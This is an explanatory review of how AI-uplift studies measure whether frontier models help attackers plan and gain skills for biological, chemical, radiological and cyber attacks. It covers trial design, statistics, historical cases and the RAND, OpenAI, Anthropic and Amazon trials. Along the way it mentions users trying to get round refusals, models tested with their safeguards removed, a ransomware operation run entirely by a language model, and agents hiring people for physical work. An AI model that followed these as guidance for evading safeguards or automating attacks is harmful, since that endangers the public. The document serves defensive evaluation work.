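# How frontier AI could help attackers plan and gain skills: the public evidence

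## What counts as a plan, a skill and uplift

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, chiefly the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model that helps a student learn biology or a programmer fix a bug could also help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. Since about 2023, AI companies, governments and academic groups have been trying to measure how much models could help with such attacks. They use ordinary words such as "plan", "skill" and "uplift" in narrow senses, which sometimes differ between research groups.

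### Information, plans, skills and materials

Suppose someone wants to make a soufflé. The fact that beaten egg whites hold air is information. A recipe is a plan because it lists the ingredients, the steps and their order. A first-time cook can follow every step and still end up with a flat soufflé, because a recipe can only describe the right texture and the cook has never felt it. The cook lacks skill. A trained chef with no ingredients or equipment has the skill but lacks the materials, and many people who have the materials and a recipe never make a soufflé because they don't intend to.

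An attack plan describes the steps, resources and order of an intended attack. Experts can grade it on paper, but the grade doesn't measure whether whoever wrote it could carry out any of the steps. In *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer based on the AI tools of autumn 2023, Batalis judged that beginners could already find the basic science without AI. Producing a biological agent also required successful laboratory work, which takes more than reading. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, adds that better information may not be enough for someone with no laboratory and no access to dangerous substances.

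Trials can leave out that last obstacle. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices (people with little or no training in the field) a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies. They warn that their results do not show whether anyone could have set up such a laboratory alone.

Tacit knowledge is the part of a skill that is hard to write down and that people gain by practice. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes three kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical, like the muscle memory of using a pipette. Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that someone could put into words but nobody has properly documented. Communal tacit knowledge emerges when people from several specialities pool what they know. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to make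 the weak and communal kinds less of a barrier but to have little effect on the somatic kind.

Sandbrink uses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example of attackers who had a plan but lacked the skill to carry it out. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and the relevant written protocols, yet failed at a key laboratory step. Sandbrink thinks tailored troubleshooting might have helped him complete it, but this is a guess, and Sandbrink acknowledges that the cult had other reasons for failing. An attacker who lacks a skill may still be able to automate the task or pay someone else to do it.

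A threat chain lists every stage an attack must pass through, from the decision to attack to its execution. The bottleneck is the stage that most limits the attack's chance of success. The idea is well established in cybersecurity. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) start from a standard seven-stage model of an intrusion and look for bottlenecks by combining incident data with experts' estimates of the resources an attacker needs at each stage.

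Suppose a hypothetical attack has four independent stages, three with a 90% chance of success and one with a 10% chance. The whole attack succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 of the time, or about 7%. An AI model that makes one of the easy stages certain raises the total to about 8%, while a model that raises the hard stage from 10% to 20% doubles it to about 15%. Real attackers retry and look for ways around obstacles, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Still, a modest gain at the bottleneck may increase the danger much more than an impressive gain at another stage.

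### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with an AI model than the same actor could with a stated baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model that repeats a dangerous fact from a library book has produced harmful content but may have provided no uplift.

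The word "uplift" is a little misleading, because it implies an improvement. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists with experience of running human uplift studies. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, calls "human uplift study" a misnomer, since some of these experiments find no improvement in performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral term "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero.

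Every uplift figure rests on four choices: the actor, the baseline, the task and the measure.

The choice of actor matters because people with different training benefit differently from the same model. University-level biology students may gain more than complete novices, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Familiarity with AI also matters. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift in someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the result might differ for the same person six months later. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they recruit students and professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's.

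The baseline is whatever the comparison group is allowed to use, usually the ordinary internet without AI models. Developers differ on which year's internet to use. According to the Frontier Model Forum in May 2025, OpenAI's framework used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's used online resources from 2023, and others used whatever was currently available. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, also compares against other publicly available research or tools.

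A moving baseline can hide a large change. If five successive models each make an actor 1.2 times as capable as the one before, each looks like a small step, but together they multiply capability by about 2.5. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares a new model, Beam, with an existing open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and rates Beam's added contribution to biological-weapons capability as immaterial. That could be true even if both models gave far more help than a search engine. A baseline fixed at a particular year avoids this problem but becomes less realistic over time. It measures how much AI as a whole has changed capability, whereas a current baseline measures what releasing a particular model would add.

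The task is nearly always a narrow part of an attack or a harmless substitute for one. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers have to restrict the routes open to participants to study anything. Finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that before anyone relies on a harmless task, researchers check that performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks, though for good reason nobody will check it against a real attack.

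The most relevant measure of uplift is whether people complete the whole task, but this is uninformative when almost nobody finishes. Partial progress and speed are more sensitive measures, although a person who reaches step eight of ten has still made nothing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the write-up of a small pilot study, recommends taking several well-defined measurements at key points during the task. That seems right, provided the researchers choose the main measurement in advance, so that they can't pick the most striking one afterwards.

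### How to read an uplift figure

A human uplift trial is a randomised trial in which chance decides who gets an AI model. The two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in results larger than luck would produce is evidence that the model made the difference. The trial can go wrong if members of the comparison group quietly use a chatbot at home, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, points out. If the chatbot helps them, the measured difference shrinks.

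Suppose 10% of the internet-only group complete a task and 15% of the AI group do. That is a gain of 5 percentage points, which is also a 50% rise, or a 1.5-fold increase. The relative figures sound more dramatic, but they hide the starting point. A fivefold increase, for example, could be a rise from one in a million to five in a million.

Suppose each group had 20 people, and three succeeded in the AI group and two in the other, so the groups differ by only one person. Even if the model had no effect and everyone had a 12.5% chance of success, the AI group would have more successes about two times in five.

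A confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range of effects compatible with the data. The method used to calculate a 95% interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Here the interval runs from roughly 17 percentage points worse with AI to 27 points better. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A study with 20 people per group has less than a one in ten chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 15%. Reaching the usual 80% power would take nearly 700 people per group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

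A finding of "no significant difference" often leaves open whether there is a difference. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in their main outcome, but their interval ran from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times that rate. They calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures).

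Researchers disagree about whether to guard more against missed effects or false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. They want at least 95% power, while accepting the usual one-in-20 risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For novel claims, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets that risk at one in 200, because early errors in a young field can set bad precedents. In the example above, the stricter limit would raise the number of people needed per group for 80% power from nearly 700 to nearly 1,200. For a safety test before a model's release, giving priority to avoiding missed effects is easier to defend, because a developer can act on evidence too weak to persuade sceptical journal reviewers. Even so, Vaccaro and colleagues' example of the smallest effect worth planning for, a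 fivefold increase, seems high, because a study just large enough to detect it could easily miss a doubling.

Their preferred measure divides the AI-assisted result by the unassisted one. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has created a new capability. That inference holds when the true baseline is zero, but a small trial cannot establish that. No successes among 20 people is compatible with a real success rate as high as 14%, so a single success in the AI group could produce an infinite ratio by luck.

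Failing to find harm is not enough to support a claim of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers set acceptable limits beforehand and then show that the effect lies within them. The guidelines also suggest stating any result in one sentence that names the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the period, the effect and its interval. For the invented trial, that sentence would be: "Among 40 novices attempting this task over eight weeks, access to this model changed completion by an estimated 5 percentage points (95% interval −17 to +27) compared with internet search." A headline such as "AI boosts success by 50%" would leave out most of this information, including the uncertainty.

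### Floor and ceiling, ability and speed

A model raises the floor when it makes more people capable of an attack. It raises the ceiling when it lets people who were already capable do worse harm. Sandbrink associated the first mainly with language models and the second with biological design tools, specialised AI systems that help design proteins and other biological agents. Developers are now combining the two by fitting chat interfaces to the specialised tools so that inexpert users can operate them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that little research exists on how much this helps. A trial in which novices attempt a known procedure tests whether a model raises the floor, not whether it raises the ceiling.

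Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", which is greater ability, from "throughput uplift", which is greater speed or volume. A fraudster whose messages fool one reader in a thousand gets one victim from 1,000 messages and 100 victims from 100,000, without becoming more persuasive. Volume matters less to someone who needs to build only one weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that experts in the relevant field will gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, with little new basic competence. The distinction does blur, though, because a ten-year project is out of reach for most people, and cutting it to one year gives them something close to a new ability.

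Trials also can't measure a change in how many people try, because researchers assign the task to every participant. Batalis and Sandbrink both point out that merely believing a chatbot makes a weapon achievable could draw in people who would otherwise never have started.

### Safeguards on or off

Commercial models come with safeguards against harmful use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. A trial that leaves them on measures how much the product could help a user at the time. If the participants do badly, the researchers may not know whether the model lacked the knowledge or the safeguards blocked it. Turning safeguards off removes much of that ambiguity. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed a pre-release model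 with its biological content filters disabled.

The result then describes what the model could contribute if its safeguards failed or someone removed them. This is close to normal use for an open-weight model, since people who download it can remove the safeguards. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the result probably overstates what most users could obtain today. The overstatement is smaller if the safeguards are weak. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on computer-based tasks, reports that safeguards did not meaningfully impede them.

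Hong and colleagues caution against reading their "safeguards off" figures as a worst case, because more practised users with better tools might get further. Safeguards can also change over time. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that what was nominally the same model had begun refusing far more requests while the team was still designing its experiment, and the earlier version was no longer available. A three-month trial on such a model would average results across several versions.

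## Three sources of skill: learning, automation and purchase

Someone who can't do part of a plan can learn to do it, get a machine to do it or pay another person to do it. These options differ in who holds the know-how afterwards. A burglar who learns to pick locks can open the next door alone. A burglar with an automatic lock-opener can open doors for as long as the device works, and one who hires a locksmith depends on the locksmith to turn up and keep quiet.

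This is an analytic distinction rather than an established theory. The closest published precedent comes from MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues how computer intruders behave. Its entry *Develop Capabilities* notes that attackers may have the skills they need in-house or may have to contract them out, and may also use AI. It treats a contractor as an extension of the attacker's own capability, provided the attacker helps set the requirements and keeps the product fairly exclusive. A companion entry, *Obtain Capabilities*, covers tools that attackers buy ready-made, download free or steal. MITRE therefore separates building a tool from obtaining one, and counts hiring a programmer as building. In a classification based on who holds the know-how, the hired programmer belongs under purchase, because the attacker still can't write the program and the programmer can quit.

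The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of biological safety evaluations divides things differently again. It puts tests of whether a model can automate or outsource steps in a single category, separate from tests of whether the model knows how to do them. That makes sense for someone testing a model, since in both cases the user doesn't have to learn the steps. It is less helpful for judging how likely an attack is to succeed, because a hired person may become suspicious and call the police, and a program running on the attacker's own computer won't.

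### How violent groups gained skill before chatbots

RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) summarises a study led by Brian Jackson, who divided terrorist groups' learning into four parts: acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it among members and storing it. Distribution and storage matter because groups lose people. If only one member can do a task, the group loses that skill when that member is arrested.

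Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, made a similar distinction between abstract technical knowledge (*techne*) and tacit, practical knowledge (*mētis*). He argued that the internet spread plenty of *techne* among Islamist militants but was a poor source of *mētis*. He thought this was probably one reason al-Qaeda had made so little use of the internet for training.

Kenney was writing about an internet of documents and forums. His conclusion may not hold for chatbots because, unlike a manual, a chatbot can try to answer a learner's question about what they just did wrong. But it still teaches through words and pictures, and the learner still has to practise somewhere.

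Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who studies the history of state and terrorist weapons programmes, has done the most sustained work on this problem in biology. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that lack of access to specialised knowledge is the greatest barrier to making such weapons, and that a programme's pace depends on how well its members create knowledge and pass it on.

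Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, gives the example of a Soviet anthrax weapon that an institute in Russia designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant received extensive protocols and samples but needed five years to succeed. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the Russian institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three further years of experiments.

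These were state-backed professionals, so the case is strong evidence that good documents may not be enough even for trained readers. It is weaker evidence of how long a small group would need, because a state arms plant was attempting something much bigger than most terrorists would.

Communal tacit knowledge tends to be lost when the team that holds it breaks up, and secrecy makes this worse. In an earlier article with the same title as the book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that covert programmes suffer most because secrecy restricts the flow of knowledge between their members.

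Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme yet uncovered outside a state, though the programme apparently harmed nobody. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, controlled about two dozen properties there and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its senior members included a medical doctor and the virologist who led the biological programme.

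Much of the detail about the cult comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. At the launch of the study's first edition, Danzig said that this kind of work required a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Bleek likewise points out that the lead scientist had trained in a neighbouring speciality and so lacked the relevant practical knowledge. The cult bought a surplus military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, but buying equipment doesn't provide experience in using it.

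The cult's organisation hindered it. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes, while ordinary members assisted, often without knowing what they were helping with. The leaders therefore had thousands of helpers but very few people with whom they could discuss a problem openly. They also struggled to stay focused on a project. In 1990 police arrested three of them over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, fearing a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. It did not seriously return to biological weapons until 1992.

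Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, attributes the failure of the cult's biological programme as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns against generalising from such a strange group to other terrorists. General incompetence can't be the whole explanation, because the same cult killed people with a chemical weapon. Bleek's most useful observation for judging AI is that several separate obstacles each seemed enough to stop the biological programme. An adviser who removed one of them would probably have left the cult stuck at the next.

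### What AI could add to each

The three sources of skill differ in ways that matter to anyone trying to prevent an attack.

| | Learning | Automation | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Often long, because practice takes time | Short once the system works | Depends on finding someone able and willing |
| Money | Mostly the cost of practice | Set-up costs, then little per repeat | A fee each time |
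| Reliability | Varies with the person and improves with feedback | Varies with the system, which may repeat an error every time | Varies with the seller's competence and honesty |
| Exposure to discovery | Practice may attract attention | A company hosting the model may notice | At least one outsider knows something |
| If the AI model is withdrawn | The skill remains, though it may fade | The skill goes too, unless the attacker has a copy | The seller remains, unless the seller relied on the same model |

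AI could help people learn by acting as a teacher and troubleshooter. Sandbrink noted that a chatbot can point out things a learner didn't know to ask about. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that a learner without the basics can't tell good guidance from bad, and that AI-generated laboratory instructions have contained critical errors. This part of the objection should weaken as models improve, because learners will have fewer errors to catch. The part that is harder to dismiss is that learners must still adapt even perfect instructions to local conditions and acquire the manual skill. Researchers have only recently begun to test in laboratories how much of that AI can replace.

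A model's contribution also depends on what its user already knows. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests that it may fill gaps in knowledge for one attacker, multiply the efforts of another and act as a collaborator for a third. Zhang borrows Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's term "sub-expert" for someone between novice and expert, who has advanced theoretical knowledge but no practical experience of weapons work. Aum's lead scientist roughly fits that description. He would have had little use for lessons in basic biology, but more for the troubleshooting that Sandbrink had in mind.

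Automation could remove the need for both a skill and colleagues. Sandbrink observed that coordinating large teams in secret had hampered the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, and expected covert programmes to benefit if AI agents let a few people do the work of many. A group like Aum would then have fewer people to train and fewer who might reveal its plans.

In biology, much of this is still a forecast. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) reports that agents can already handle the first steps of choosing and operating specialised biological software. It predicts that they will coordinate longer chains of work "in the near future". It also says an agent might make the practical work of an attack easier by managing tasks and adjusting plans, without making the underlying science easier.

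Automation is further along in computer crime. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's earlier remark that language models "flatten the learning curve" for malicious actors. It also describes JadePuffer, identified in July 2026 as the first documented ransomware operation (an attack that holds data or systems to ransom) performed entirely by a language model. An attacker who uses a model to learn more easily must still acquire the skills, whereas the person behind a fully automated operation needs only enough skill to start it, although that may still be a fair amount.

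AI could help attackers buy skill by helping them find people and direct their work. Sandbrink mentioned that models might be used to recruit, coerce or manipulate scientists, but didn't pursue the subject because the danger wasn't specific to biology. Less dramatically, a model could help a buyer describe a job and judge the result. Buyers who know nothing about a field are easy to cheat, especially in a criminal deal, where they can't sue. But like learners, they couldn't tell whether the model's assessment was sound.

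The last row of the table depends heavily on who controls the model. Zhang separates laboratories and computer systems that an attacker uses with someone else's permission from those the attacker owns, because a third party can revoke permission. Much the same distinction applies to AI models. A developer can close an account on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

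A downloaded model also changes the problem that Jackson described. Teaching a skill to ten members of a group takes effort, and any of them may leave or go to prison, whereas copying a file to ten computers distributes and stores an automated skill with almost no effort. If open-weight models are good enough at a task, a group may therefore keep an automated skill longer than a learned one, the reverse of what one would expect with a hosted chatbot.

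### Cases that don't fit neatly

A novice can follow a model's instructions correctly without understanding them. This looks like learning because a person did the work. One way to check is to have the novice repeat a slightly changed version of the task without the model. A novice who has learned will probably cope with the change, rather than get stuck like someone who was only relaying instructions.

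*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the pilot study mentioned earlier, defines "real uplift" by a naive actor's real-world skills. A trial that leaves the model available until the end can't show whether participants gained those skills or relied on the model's. The difference may not matter for a single attack, since the attacker has to succeed only once, but it matters a great deal if the attacker wants to repeat the task or the developer withdraws the model halfway through. Most real novices probably do some of both, improving their manual skills through practice while still relying on the model to diagnose problems.

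A criminal tool with a language model inside is hard to classify for a different reason. It combines purchase with automation. If a seller offers a subscription to software that writes fraudulent emails, the customer is buying access to an automated skill. The seller may be no better at writing such emails than the customer is, because the know-how is in the model.

The arrangement shares a weakness with purchase, because another person knows about the deal, and one with automation, because the quality depends on the system. If the seller relies on a hosted model, the developer can cut off every customer by closing one account. The developer can't do this if the seller runs a downloaded model.

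The third case is an AI agent that hires a person, which online marketplaces have made possible. If an agent hires a translator because it can't translate the text itself, the translation is a purchased skill, and the agent has automated only the finding and paying. If it hires someone with no training and dictates every movement, the agent supplies the skill and the attacker has bought only physical labor.

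Legitimate science already has something close to the second arrangement. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes early examples in which AI drives the design of experiments and people carry out the physical work. Aum's rank and file were in a somewhat similar position, though their instructions came from people. Workers who don't know a job's purpose have less reason to report it, so the attacker's risk of exposure depends on how much the workers understand as well as how many people are involved.

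In all three cases, the labels are easier to apply to small tasks. Running an experiment might be part learned, part automated and part bought, while deciding what to change after a failure is usually easier to classify.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack has four steps, with invented success chances of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. The overall chance is again the product of the four. Published risk models use a similar structure, and Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, describes AI as a "coach" for some of the stages.

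| Change | Calculation | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 2% |
| AI teaching raises the second step to 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 3.6% |
| Automation raises the third step to 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 8% |
| A hired person does the third step | 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.5) × 0.5 | 6% |

The hired person in the last row has a 0.6 chance of doing the job properly and a 0.5 chance of not reporting the attacker, so the step has a 0.3 chance of succeeding.

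Teaching has the smallest effect because it improves the second step, while the bottleneck is the third. Even a perfect teacher who made the second step certain to succeed could only double the overall chance of success, to 4%, while making the third step certain would multiply it by ten. In this example, an automated system that fails more often than it works adds more danger than an excellent tutor. In another attack, the bottleneck might be the step that the tutor teaches.

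The hired person is better at the third step than the machine, but the risk of being reported outweighs that advantage. If the chance of not being reported rose above two-thirds, purchase would become the more dangerous option. If it fell to 20%, the overall chance of success would be 2.4%, barely more than with no help. So whether contractors notice and report suspicious work can matter as much as how competent they are.

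Small gains compound across steps, as they do across successive models. If a model made each step a fifth more likely to succeed, the overall chance of success would roughly double, to about 4.1%.

This arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one doesn't change the chances of success at the others. Real attacks violate this assumption in several ways.

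The same people usually attempt several steps. If two steps are independent and each succeeds half the time, both succeed 25% of the time. Now suppose that half of all groups are competent and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. Each step still succeeds 50% of the time on average, but both succeed in 41% of attempts. Multiplying the averages understates the danger from a mixed population because the successes cluster in the competent groups.

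The steps also have to fit together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that weapons programmes fail at integration, when parts or knowledge from different sources don't match. Export controls work partly by causing such mismatches, because they force covert programmes to buy whatever they can from various suppliers. In the example, a purchased third step might produce something the attacker doesn't know how to use. If that cut the chance of success at the fourth step from 0.5 to 0.2, the overall chance with a hired person would fall from 6% to 2.4%, and most of the gain from buying the skill would disappear.

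Finally, a report to the police can end the whole attempt, unlike an ordinary failure. Suppose the attacker can try the third step up to three times. If an automated system works 40% of the time and its failures are unrelated, at least one try succeeds in 78% of cases, which raises the whole attack's chance of success from 8% to about 16%. With hired people, half of the tries end in a report that stops the attack, so allowing three tries raises the third step's chance of success only from 30% to about 37%, and the whole attack's from 6% to about 7%. Monitoring of hosted models can narrow this gap, since a developer that spots the first automated try may close the account before the second.

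## Experiments in which people write attack plans

In a planning trial, researchers ask people to play an attacker and write a plan for an attack. As in other human uplift trials, the researchers normally choose at random who gets an AI model. Experts then score the plans, ideally without knowing who had the model, because a grader who expects AI to help may give its users higher scores.

The method is popular partly because it needs no laboratory. It also tests more than a quiz does, since writing a plan requires choosing between options, ordering the steps and noticing when steps conflict.

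### The 2024 trials

The first well-known trial with an internet-only comparison group came from RAND. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, divided 45 researchers into 15 teams of three. Twelve were main teams, meant to combine experience in strategy, biology and language models. RAND wrote four scenarios and gave each to three main teams, one with only the internet and two that also had a language model from summer 2023. Each participant had seven weeks and could spend up to 80 hours on their team's attack plan.

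Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied the two kinds of score and took the square root, which penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 3 on both gets a 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2. The report doesn't mention hiding from the experts which teams had a model.

The main teams with a model averaged 3.30 and those without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). This p-value covers only the 12 main teams, though later accounts sometimes apply it to all 15. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point, and would have needed ten times the sample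 to detect a change of 0.22.

The results of the three extra teams suggest that the people mattered more than the models. Two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI came last and third from last, although both had a model. The other team, made up of language-model specialists, scored highest. After reading its chat logs, the researchers attributed its success to diligent reading of the academic literature rather than to the model. Its plan also did not go through the experts' group discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, a bigger change than access to a model made.

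Safeguards also made one of the two models refuse so many questions that its teams went back to searching the web. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of the time. That conclusion is too strong for a trial of 12 teams, some of which had a model that often refused to answer, and they concede elsewhere in the report that their results could not rule out a risk.

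OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with a narrower task. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Each participant worked alone and answered five research questions, one for each stage from the idea to the release of a biological agent. Every question concerned a different agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a weapon. The trial therefore tested separate parts of a plan without requiring participants to fit them together. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

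On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. Without such a correction, about one in 20 tests of a useless product would appear significant by chance. But OpenAI notes that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

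The model appeared to help experts more than students, but the trial can't separate the effect of the participants' training from the effect of the model's safeguards. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The experts' answers also became more complete, by 0.82 points, but OpenAI suspects that some of this gain only reflects longer answers. People searching the web often don't bother to record a detail they find, whereas language models write everything down.

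### Anthropic's 2025 trials

Anthropic's next trials found much larger uplift. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which surveys earlier trials, reports an uplift of 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

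The models had improved a good deal since 2023, which probably explains part of the difference. But Anthropic had also removed the refusals that frustrated RAND's teams, and its participants had much less time. RAND's best team succeeded by reading papers for weeks. A comparison group with only two days can't do that, so a model that just finds and summarises the same papers faster will look more valuable. Some of the 2.53 uplift may come from speed, and that part would shrink if both groups had a month.

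The ratios don't include the starting point either. The groups are so small that one very skilled or unmotivated participant can noticeably change the average. The survey classifies Anthropic's statistics as descriptive, meaning they have no significance test.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ones. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Anthropic called the step precautionary and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", so the two ratios don't necessarily mark a threshold between 1.7 and 2.5. Anthropic also reported, according to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, that both models made critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding, so a plan that scores 2.5 times as high as another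 can still contain a mistake that ruins it.

### From scratch or revised: the 2026 Amazon study

In July 2026, Amazon and the contractor Nemesys Insights published a trial more than five times the size of OpenAI's. They invited over 7,000 people. More than 2,000 registered, and 527 were usable participants. The group sizes in their results add up to 531, but the difference doesn't affect the findings. Participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. A radiological weapon spreads harmful radiation without a nuclear explosion.

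For three of the four domains, participants had to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but not finished a degree in it. Amazon's team reasoned that people with no training couldn't act on a model's guidance and that people with more training didn't need it. The second claim is doubtful because it leaves out the "sub-expert" with advanced theory but no practical experience, for whom good troubleshooting might matter most.

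*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* divides the participants into three groups:

| Group | First session (six hours) | Second session (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Plans with a search engine | None |
| Model | Plans with the AI model | None |
| Crossover | Plans with a search engine | Revises the plan with the AI model |

This let Amazon's team make two comparisons. To measure what they call generative uplift, they compared the plans that the model group wrote from scratch with all the first-session plans written without the model. To measure revisionist uplift, they compared the crossover group's revised plans with the same people's original ones.

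An attacker who has a grievance but no plan needs help writing one, while an attacker with a half-finished plan needs help improving it. A model might be good at drafting plans but bad at revising them, for instance if it leads people to drop sound ideas. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions.

The second comparison doesn't separate the model's help from the benefit of extra time. The crossover group spent four more hours on their plans, which would improve most people's work, and nobody revised a plan without the model. A fourth group that revised with only a search engine would have separated the two effects. The comparison of plans written from scratch is therefore more trustworthy.

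The grading was more careful than in earlier trials. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Staff first removed clues such as references to a language model's output. The experts judged each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, so that one bad step didn't lower the scores for later stages. They rated technical accuracy and completeness, and estimated the chances that the plan would succeed and that the authorities would stop the attacker.

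Amazon's team defined "material uplift" in advance. A gain had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and at least 10% of the scale, which is 10 percentage points for a probability. The size requirement matters in a big trial, which can detect differences too small to be important. A gain on one measure at one stage of the attack was enough to count as material uplift, but it had to meet both requirements in both comparisons.

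In the published results, only the radiological domain met the rule. Biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. For chemical weapons, the model improved the practical side of revised plans but not the science, and the improvement was below the threshold.

The radiological verdict is hard to reconcile with the rule, because the evidence that the model helped with plans written from scratch is much clearer than the evidence that the domain met the full rule. The written results describe significant gains in the technical quality of radiological plans written from scratch, but don't describe a matching gain for revised plans. The list of follow-up work also includes investigating why the model provided generative uplift. Technical experts gave the radiological plans written from scratch a 28% average chance of delivering the weapon, against 17% for the revised plans. The revised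 plans could still have met the rule, because it compares them with the crossover group's originals, which might have been even worse.

The rule may be too demanding. A model could help an attacker who starts from nothing even if it wouldn't improve an existing plan. Requiring a pass on both comparisons puts avoiding false alarms first, which is the wrong priority for a safety test. A developer would do better to treat a clear pass on either comparison as a reason to act. Amazon's team did act on the radiological result, whether or not it strictly met the rule.

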